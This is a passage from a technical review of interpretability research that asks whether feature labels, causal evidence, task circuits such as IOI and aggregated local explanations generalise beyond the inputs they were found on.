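The share of inputs with "the same mechanism" also depends on what counts as the same. If the mechanism behind 36+59 is the "_6 + _9" lookup, at most 200 of the 10,000 sums (2%) should share it. If it is any last-digit lookup combined with any rough estimate of the total, perhaps nearly all of the sums share it. A researcher who chooses the criterion after seeing the examples can therefore make the share large or small.

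*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* judges circuits by their function, testing whether a circuit found on one group of inputs also works on another. By this standard, circuits with different connections can still carry out the same computation. To check that the test could fail, the paper also applies its method to small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, and the method distinguished the two rules. The transfer test compares average accuracy, though, so it could miss a small group of exceptions. In the main experiment, it could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

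Finally, *D* may be the wrong distribution. The 10,000 sums all had the form "calc: a+b=", but someone who wants to know how the model adds up a restaurant bill cares about other prompts. If no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as it was in *D*, the share of inputs lacking the mechanism grows by at most a factor of *k*, so 1% becomes at most 5% when *k* is 5. The sample supports no bound for inputs that *D* never produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a model together with its input distribution as what researchers explain. On that view, explaining how the model does the sums doesn't yet explain how it adds up the bill, even though the weights are the same.

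### Labels read off a feature's top examples

The usual way of labelling a neuron or feature violates several of these premises. Researchers search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most and describe what those inputs have in common. The label is based only on extreme cases from one dataset, but researchers then use it to describe the neuron or feature on every other input.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neuron 221 in BERT's final layer and looked up the sentences that activated it most in different datasets. In questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have confidently given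 the neuron a label that didn't fit the others.

As a test of how general this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top-activating examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. However, a typical neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the network's activations, about the same rate as for neurons. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

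Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so the most extreme sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Some patterns did extend beyond the most extreme sentences. In about 27% of the neuron-word pairs they tested on the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. The figure was 23% for the Wikipedia passages, and only about 7% of pairs showed such a trend in both datasets. They advised testing every label on several datasets.

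That was a small model by today's standards, and the team annotated only 25 neurons. Single neurons are also typically polysemantic, but sparse features haven't removed the problem. When Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature in 2025, every example they looked at fitted both labels, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The labels differ only on sums such as 7+8, which end in 5 but don't activate the feature. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5 and only 200 of those pair a 6 with a 9, so the mistaken label would have been wrong about the other 800.

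Looking at weaker activations would not have helped, because the team's display already included examples at every level from the maximum down towards zero. Examples on which a feature is active can show that a property is present whenever the feature fires, but not that the feature fires whenever the property is present. Testing that requires looking at inputs where the feature might have fired and didn't.

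Ameisen and colleagues made other mistakes of this kind. They had trouble telling apart features for rough sizes at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded just to certain inputs or only seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. They expect the problem to be much worse for something like refusal, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can list every possible input.

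### The argument for causal evidence

A label based on examples rests on a correlation between a feature and a property of the text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims will generalise only if researchers match each claim to the right kind of causal evidence. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals each need stronger evidence than the one before. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

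- Association: the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that one can read refusal off the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal.
- Intervention: overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. This establishes an effect under the conditions tested. There may be other mechanisms, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).
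- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse. This is a fact about a single run. Extending it to other inputs takes a further model of how the parts interact.

The strongest causal evidence here concerns just one input. Evidence can be strongly causal without covering many inputs, and a claim about a mechanism across a whole distribution needs evidence that does both.

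A claim does not always need causal evidence to generalise. If a probe predicts refusal correctly on 92% of a large random sample from *D*, it will do about as well on the rest of *D*, even if nobody has intervened on the model. Claims about mechanisms do need causal evidence, because they are claims about causes. Correlations also may not hold when the inputs change. Suppose the layer actually encodes whether a prompt mentions weapons, and the model refuses most such prompts for some other reason. The layer would predict refusal well in ordinary use but badly on history essays about wars.

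Causal evidence is also not enough by itself, because the result of an intervention may not generalise. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which researchers successfully edited a model, but the edit stopped working when they paraphrased the prompt.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reason to expect this, which it calls overdetermination. If two pathways can each produce the refusal on every prompt tested, ablating either one changes nothing, because the other takes over. If researchers disable both, restoring either one brings the refusal back. They could therefore report either pathway as "the mechanism", and the two reports would lead to different predictions about a new prompt on which only one pathway works. Testing another thousand prompts of the old kind would not show which prediction is right. Ablating the pathways separately and together would at least show that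 there are two. Joshi and colleagues recognise the problem, and ask researchers to state which rival explanations their evidence cannot tell apart and under what conditions an effect found in one distribution should hold in another.

They tried to measure how often claims go beyond the evidence in a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a stronger kind of causal evidence than the method provides. This figure is uncertain, partly because a language model did the main annotation and agreement between the seven models that repeated it was moderate. The scheme also counts words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" as claims of the strongest kind, even if the paper qualifies them elsewhere. Reclassifying the claims that depended only on such conventional wording lowered the figure to 47%. Most importantly for our question, the score compares kinds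 of evidence and doesn't measure how often papers generalize from a few inputs to many, although the study mentions that pattern too.

Nobody has yet tested this argument directly by checking whether claims that meet this standard hold up better on new inputs than claims that don't. Joshi and colleagues describe such prospective validation as future work.

### The distribution-shift theorem

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives a theorem about what happens when the inputs change. It treats an explanation as a rule for making predictions. Let *g*(*x*) be the explanation's loss on an input *x* minus the true model's loss. The theorem assumes that the two do almost equally well on *D*, so that the mean of *g* is within *ε* of zero. It also assumes that the explanation is systematically worse on some region *A* of inputs, where the mean of *g* is at least *δ*.

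Now make region *A* more common. Draw from *D* with probability 1 − *λ*, and from the part of *D* inside *A* with probability *λ*. The mean of *g* under the new distribution is

(1 − *λ*) E[*g*] + *λ* E[*g* | *A*] ≥ −(1 − *λ*)*ε* + *λδ* ≥ *λδ* − *ε*.

The true model's loss changes by at most *λB*, where *B* is the largest possible loss. A modest shift in the distribution can therefore reveal flaws in an explanation that looked almost perfect.

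Suppose an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs and right on the rest, while the model is always right. Testing the explanation on 300 examples without finding an error would not rule out an error rate of roughly 1%. With *λ* = 0.2, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. The exact rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%.

The mathematics is correct, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption that region *A* exists. An explanation can be simpler than the model and still match it on every input, because it can leave out how the weights are arranged without getting any output wrong. For example, "It adds the two numbers" is far simpler than the weights of the small addition network that researchers have fully verified, and it predicts the right output for every input. Li argues that any simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs, so the conclusion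 that every simplifying explanation fails on some suitably chosen distribution is too strong.

The theorem also concerns predictions, and Li applies it to tabular data such as customer records. An explanation can predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong mechanism, and then there is no region *A* for a shift to expose. Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that predict about equally well. The combination may make fewer errors, but it is still a prediction rule, so the theorem applies to it too if there is a region where it fails.

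How worrying the result is depends on who chooses the inputs. The shift in the example replaces only a fifth of the distribution, but it makes the troublesome inputs about 21 times as common. Ordinary changes in what people ask a model may never have so large an effect. But someone looking for jailbreaks tries prompts until one works and then keeps using it, so an explanation of refusal that holds on 99% of normal requests could fail on nearly all of theirs.

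## Whether a task has a single circuit

Researchers often describe a model's mechanism over many inputs as a task circuit, a single circuit assigned to a whole task by pooling evidence from many prompts. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the model should continue with "Mary", not "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 and worked out a circuit for it in GPT-2 small by hand. Later researchers automated the search, which let them compare circuits across prompts, tasks and methods. These comparisons give good reason to doubt that a task has just one circuit.

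### From many prompts to one circuit

The automated search pairs each prompt with a corrupted partner that has a different answer, for example one in which Mary and John swap roles. Activation patching from the partner gives an exact score for each part of the model, but it is slow, so researchers usually approximate it. A widely used approximation, called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), multiplies two quantities:

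score = (change in the part's activation between the two prompts) × (sensitivity of the output to that activation).

It averages the sensitivity over several points on the way from one prompt to the other.

Researchers then average each part's score over all the prompts, rank the parts and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves most of the behaviour, usually at least 80% by the faithfulness score. Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in the average. Another option is to find a circuit for each prompt separately and keep the parts that appear in some minimum share of the circuits, such as half.

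Both procedures return exactly one circuit, whatever the prompts are. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this assumes a single mechanism for the whole task, and that no step in the usual procedure tests the assumption. To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B handles differently, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

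The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, so it was useless for the second task. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for entity binding, and 2% to neither. It was essentially the two circuits merged, but its faithfulness scores did not reveal this. If the prompts of an ordinary task involved two mechanisms, measuring faithfulness could fail to reveal that too.

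### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search as a problem of estimating a mean. Let *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) be the effect of patching edge *e* on prompt *x* with its value from the partner *x*′. The quantity of interest is the mean over the whole distribution,

*μ*(*e*) = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′)],

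but researchers have only a sample of prompts. They estimate *μ*(*e*) for every edge and apply a cut-off, so the resulting circuit depends on the sample and the cut-off as well as on the model.

For GPT-2 small, they computed these effects exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

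An average can still be precise with this much variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 400 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. The instability comes largely from the cut-off, because a tiny change in the data can change which side of it edges with nearly equal scores fall on.

Méloux and colleagues measured the instability by drawing 100 new datasets from the original, sampling with replacement, and searching for a circuit using each one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

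Oddly, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did, with an index of 0.80. This may be partly because a sample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and so contains less information. The paraphrasing test also covered only two of the three tasks.

The choice of settings can matter even more. In one task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, as in the "1732 to 17" example. On this task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits in a small Llama model that disagreed with the model about equally often (on 20% and 19% of examples). One circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28, but they shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086.

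Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report how stable their circuits are under resampling, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. However, the circuits from their resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of examples on average. Many of these circuits described the model poorly, and more faithful ones might be more stable.

### Consistency and specificity

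A stable task circuit could still be a bad summary. It might leave out most of what the model uses on any particular prompt, or contain only parts that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call a circuit consistent if it avoids the first problem and specific if it avoids the second. They measured both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

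For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit *S* contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these. If *C*ᵢ is the circuit for prompt *i*, then

reuse = average over prompts of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|.

A reuse of 90% means that the task circuit covers, on average, nine tenths of the circuit for a single prompt.

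For specificity, they ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task. Let Δ(*A*, *B*) be the fall in accuracy on task *A* after ablating the circuit for task *B*. Then

specificity gap of *A* = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over the other five tasks.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

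They did all this for two kinds of unit, components and neurons. Components are whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. Neurons are far smaller, and each model has at least 229,376. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP calculates sensitivity differently from EAP-IG and, like attribution graphs, holds attention patterns fixed.

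| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

So the same components recur from prompt to prompt, but they are largely the same for every task. Neurons are more specific to a task, but few of them recur across its prompts. Ablating those few reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of other neurons did, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy, except on IOI.

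The component figures are less informative than they look. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuit for a single prompt contains 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so high reuse was almost guaranteed. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block in the model also doesn't explain much about how the model does addition.

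In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads made up between half and three quarters of the EAP-IG task circuits, but the specificity gap was still close to zero. The circuits also included many of the MLP blocks (between 17 and 28 of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, on an average prompt), and a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. The gap could therefore be zero just because each circuit contains parts that every task needs. To look for components specific to one task, Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated only the components exclusive to one of them. For five of the six tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

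The two scoring methods also differ in which components they rate as important. Their scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, since the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

The broad contrast between components and neurons still holds, because it appears with both methods. But high reuse shows only that a method picks out the same components each time, which it could also do if it were consistently wrong. It doesn't establish that the model relies on those components throughout the task. With RelP, ablating the chosen components did only slightly more damage than ablating random ones of the same types, so its small specificity gap may partly reflect circuits that don't matter much for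 any task.

Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. Features were about as specific as neurons, and the task circuits needed about a tenth as many.

### Prompt families

The prompts of a task may fall into a few groups even if no single circuit covers them all. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in IOI by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

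Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does, which attribution graphs take as given. Before normalisation, the score that a head gives to position *s* when it is working on position *d* is

*x*(*d*)ᵀ Ω *x*(*s*),

where *x* is the residual stream at each position and Ω is a table of weights that belongs to the head. The method splits Ω into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction at each of the two positions. Whatever an earlier component has written along one of these directions is a candidate "signal". The method removes the most influential candidates one at a time until the head's attention to *s* falls below a threshold, and counts the removed ones as the causes. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals, and so works backwards from the answer. This takes one run of the model and no corrupted prompts, so it is practical for thousands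 of prompts. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, however.

The dataset had 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In the ABBA order, the person who receives the object comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave…"). In BABA, the giver comes first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave…"). Franco and colleagues treated each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the direction that carried its signal, and defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index. They then grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

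The three models they studied gave three different results:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made no clear difference within each half.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- In Gemma 2 2B, there was some tendency to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups cut across both name order and wording.

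Dividing the prompts by how they look would therefore have required a different division for each model. The groups were also harder to see when the description of a circuit listed only heads and MLP blocks than when it was more detailed, so studies that use whole components may miss such differences.

To summarise a family, Franco and colleagues pick a representative circuit, the member with the smallest total distance to all the others:

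*ĉ* = the circuit *c* in the family that minimises Σᵢ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*).

Because this is always the circuit of an actual prompt, it can't merge two mechanisms the way an average can. But it doesn't show how much the rest of the family varies.

In GPT-2 small, the two representatives share a head in layer 9 that copies the right name to the output, but the head responds to different signals in each. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". This signal leads the copying head to attend to "Kelly". The signal can't identify the right name in ABBA prompts, where that name comes first, and there the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

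This account compares one prompt from each family, and some of its labels may be wrong. The label fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. Circuits also differed more between less closely related languages. The correlation between circuit distance and the languages' genetic distance was 0.88, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

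### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Circuits can differ even when the model does the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* criticizes Franco and colleagues for not testing whether the circuit from one family of prompts also works on another, and shows why this test matters.

In the paper's copying task, the model sees a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word in the sequence. The task is the same whichever words appear, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

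Circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequency. The difference in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but it was statistically clear in every model. The search seems to have picked different edges each time from many interchangeable ones, so this difference is weak evidence that the models have special mechanisms for rare words. Edges found only in one frequency band's circuits helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own band, and only 1% to 2% of these edges reappeared in every repeat of the search. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

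The circuits were imperfect substitutes for one another. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but those found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that were as different as possible. After finding one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all the model's other edges were set to zero.

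That shows that a circuit that can do the task is not necessarily *the* circuit for the task. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses both, because setting more than 30,000 edges to zero is a very unusual condition and the search was designed to find whatever works under it. Removing the first circuit from the full model also reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. So the second circuit does not simply take over when the first is removed.

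Neither result rules out Franco and colleagues' families. Random choices between interchangeable edges would not sort GPT-2's circuits neatly by name order. Name order also changes the answer's position in the prompt, whereas word frequency doesn't change the copying problem. But a neat split doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, and a transfer test on these families would be much better evidence.

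Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on other versions of IOI and on three more tasks. They wrote 32 variants that, for example, changed the number of people, changed the grammar, or replaced names with single letters. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another, and counted a failure if that circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Out of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

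The 7 pairs, which include at least one IOI pair in each model, are the best evidence so far that a model can use different mechanisms within one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because the mechanism for a harder variant may include the one for an easier variant. Even a small shortfall counted as a failure if it exceeded the noise.

Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

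Some of the variation between prompts probably comes from using units as small as features. A prompt about Mary and one about Kelly may need different features for the two names even if the model chooses between names in the same way. Li and Subramani found evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

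In addition problems, the model uses separate lookup features for different digits, but it may still be applying the same method to each. Low reuse of neurons or features is therefore weak evidence that the model uses many different methods.

### Families as the unit of explanation

One reply is that circuits are still a good unit of explanation, as long as each one covers a family of prompts instead of a task. Franco and colleagues' representative circuits are one way of doing this. Rai and colleagues argue more generally that a circuit should cover the prompts on which the model does the same computation, whatever task they belong to.

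They also tested whether they could find such groups without knowing which variant each prompt came from. Their method scores every edge on every prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and then finds a circuit for each cluster. For the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, and to some extent in a fifth. Random grouping produced such circuits in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, even though the researchers had specified the number of clusters.

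The families may also have no natural boundaries. In one of the entity-binding experiments, the model had to recall an item from one of eight positions in a list. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 at that position and 0.27 at the eighth. But the circuits changed gradually. Those for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth by 0.41. One could divide these prompts into two families or four, and the data don't clearly favour either. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that changes with the input, which would suit a case like this.

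Grouping prompts into families fits the evidence on IOI in GPT-2 small better than a single task circuit does. This is not yet enough to support claims about a distribution, which also require knowing how common each family is. In Franco and colleagues' data, half of the prompts were ABBA because the researchers wrote them that way, and every prompt followed a template. Ordinary text would require a rule for assigning each new prompt to a family, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to do this.

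## Combining many single-example explanations

A search for a task circuit averages over prompts before anyone has explained a single one of them. The alternative is to explain each example separately and then combine the explanations. This is aggregation, and researchers did it with importance scores for inputs long before they had attribution graphs. It always involves three choices:

- **Matching:** what counts as the same element in two explanations.
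- **Pooling:** how to turn many values for an element into one result, for example with a mean, a count or a set of clusters.
- **Disagreement:** what to report about examples that the combined explanation doesn't fit.

The pooling method matters because opposite effects can cancel in a mean, as they did for the attention head that helped on half of its inputs and hurt on the rest. Clustering the explanations would keep those two groups separate.

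### From importance scores to subpopulations

Matching is easy in a table of data, because a column such as "income" means the same thing in every row. It is harder in images, where the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that averaging each pixel's importance over many pictures therefore doesn't reveal which pixels matter in general. They instead score concepts, such as "red" or "striped", which can recur anywhere in an image.

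A concept here is a direction in one layer of the network. Researchers find it by training a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from other examples. An earlier method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how the output would respond to a small step in that direction. Its score is the share of images on which the response is positive. The score ignores the size of the response, so a tiny effect with a consistent sign can score as high as a large one.

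Schrouff and colleagues showed the problem with a small network that learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The colour of the bars was random, and the network classified every test image correctly without relying on it. TCAV still gave a significant result for colour in two of the three layers. They then replaced the sign with an amount, calculated by adding up the output's response along a path from a neutral input to the image. When they averaged these amounts, colour no longer seemed to matter. However, opposite effects on different images can still cancel out in the average.

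Another approach is to skip averaging and show people a few complete explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a version of this, called SP-LIME, along with LIME. The user decides how many explanations to read, and the algorithm looks for a set *V* of that size with the highest coverage:

coverage(*V*) = sum of *I*ⱼ over every feature *j* that appears in at least one explanation in *V*.

Here *I*ⱼ is the importance of feature *j* over the whole dataset. An explanation that repeats features already in the set adds nothing, so the algorithm tends to pick explanations that use different features. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) criticises SP-LIME for not reporting how many examples each explanation represents. One of five chosen explanations might fit 90% of the data and the other four only a handful of cases.

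Clustering can supply those numbers. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters heatmaps of the pixels that mattered, which can expose a group of images that a classifier gets right for a bad reason, such as a copyright tag that appears on many photographs of horses. Ibrahim and colleagues developed a similar method for tables of data, called global attribution mapping (GAM):

1. Take the absolute value of every importance score and rescale each explanation so that its scores add up to 1.
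2. Measure the distance between each pair of explanations by how differently they rank the features, giving more weight to important features. If feature *i* has ranks *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ in the two explanations, and rescaled scores *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ, one version of the distance is the sum of *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² over all features.
3. Sort the explanations into *K* clusters, each built around its most central member.
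4. Report that central explanation and the number of examples in its cluster.

To test GAM, Ibrahim and colleagues made a dataset in which only feature A was informative for half of the examples and only feature B for the other half. GAM split 2,000 test examples into a group of 953, with a weight of 0.93 on A, and a group of 1,047, with a weight of 0.95 on B. When they made A the informative feature in 75% of examples, the group for A contained 72% of them. The group sizes were close to the true proportions in both tests, although this was a very easy problem.

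The groups were less distinct on real data about which mushrooms are poisonous. With one attribution method, spore print colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour was the most important for the rest. But on average, the three groups shared eight of their ten most important features.

GAM therefore summarizes which inputs matter for which examples, but doesn't explain how the network uses those inputs. The user chooses *K*, so the number of groups is not necessarily a fact about the model. Because GAM takes absolute values, it also can't separate opposite effects. If living in a city helped half of the loan applicants and hurt the others, GAM would put them all in one group as long as their other scores were alike.

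### Explanations that recur on other examples

A summary of 1,000 explanations might fit only those 1,000 examples. One way to check is to split the examples, combine the explanations within each part and compare the results. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026).

They use two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when all other concepts are erased from its activations. For a picture of a ship, for example, "harbour" alone may be enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer. In both cases, "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would have the same effect.

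Two explanations count as the same only if they contain exactly the same concepts, each with the same sign (present or absent). Pooling means counting how many images each explanation applies to. Canizales and colleagues took images on which a model behaved in the same way, such as trucks that it misclassified, and randomly divided them into two sets. In most cases, the most frequent explanations in one set were also among the most frequent in the other.

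For each of the four behaviours discussed in detail, at least one way of erasing concepts needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image. The other ways generally needed no more than ten. Most of the remaining explanations applied to only a few images each.

The number of valid explanations per image makes full coverage less impressive. A single image often had dozens or hundreds, and in one case the average was more than 10,000, so it is easier to find a few that cover every image. One of the three search algorithms also increases the overlap by testing each image's explanations on all the other images.

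Some of the common explanations were also strange. When one model correctly classified satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that applied to the most images. The model may rely on something odd, or the direction labelled "fairy" may represent something else. We can't determine which by checking whether the explanation recurs on new images, because a mislabelled direction would recur just as reliably.

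This method provides causal evidence because it changes the activations and measures the resulting answer. But the result only summarizes which concepts suffice and doesn't explain how the network turns them into an answer.

### When the global explanation is easier to compute

As *Local vs. Global Interpretability* found, the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine a neural network's answer can be easier to find for all inputs than for one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* extends this comparison to sets that are only usually enough. If *f* is the model, *x* an input and *S* a set of features, the local score is

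*v*(*S*, *x*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* matches *x* on every feature in *S*),

where *z* is a random input from the distribution *D*. The global score is the average of *v*(*S*, *x*) over inputs *x* drawn from *D*. A set counts as an explanation, or "sufficient reason", if its score is at least some threshold *δ*, such as 0.9.

The two scores behave differently when the set grows. Suppose a model rejects only loan applicants who have both high debts and a low income. Half of all applicants have high debts, half have a low income, and the two are independent. The model approves an applicant with high debts and a high income. If we fix nothing, a random applicant is also approved 75% of the time. Fixing the high debts lowers this to 50%, so adding that fact about the applicant makes the explanation worse. Fixing the income as well raises it to 100%.

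The average over all applicants never falls in this way. It is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with debts fixed and 100% with both features fixed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves in general that adding a feature never lowers the global score.

That allows a simple search, which starts with all the features and removes one at a time, as long as the score stays at or above *δ*. When no single feature can be removed, no group can be either, because removing more features never raises the global score. With the local score, the same search can stop at a set that still contains a smaller explanation.

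The exact results for neural networks and tree ensembles are as follows, where *D* is a finite dataset:

- An algorithm can find a global explanation from which no feature can be removed in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm exists for local explanations unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.
- For the smallest possible global explanation, a greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the minimum size if the dataset is fixed and the features are independent. For local explanations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one example.

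The same results hold for contrastive explanations, the sets of features whose change alters the answer.

The global explanation is easier partly because it guarantees less about each input. It can score high overall and still fail on some inputs, just as a circuit can be faithful on average but not on every input. With *n* features, the number of minimal global explanations can also grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√*n*, so two researchers could report different sets of features and both be right.

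Koriche and Bounia (2026) warn in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that when there are many features, a dataset covers only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so an explanation that suits the dataset may miss how the model combines features elsewhere. They instead assume that the features are independent and that every combination of values can occur. For a yes-or-no classifier that researchers can query freely, their algorithm finds, with any chosen probability below 1, a set of at most *k* features whose global error (1 minus the global score) is within *ε* of the best possible. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (*ck*/*ε*)ᵏ, where *c* is the largest number of values that any feature can take, so it grows very quickly with *k*.

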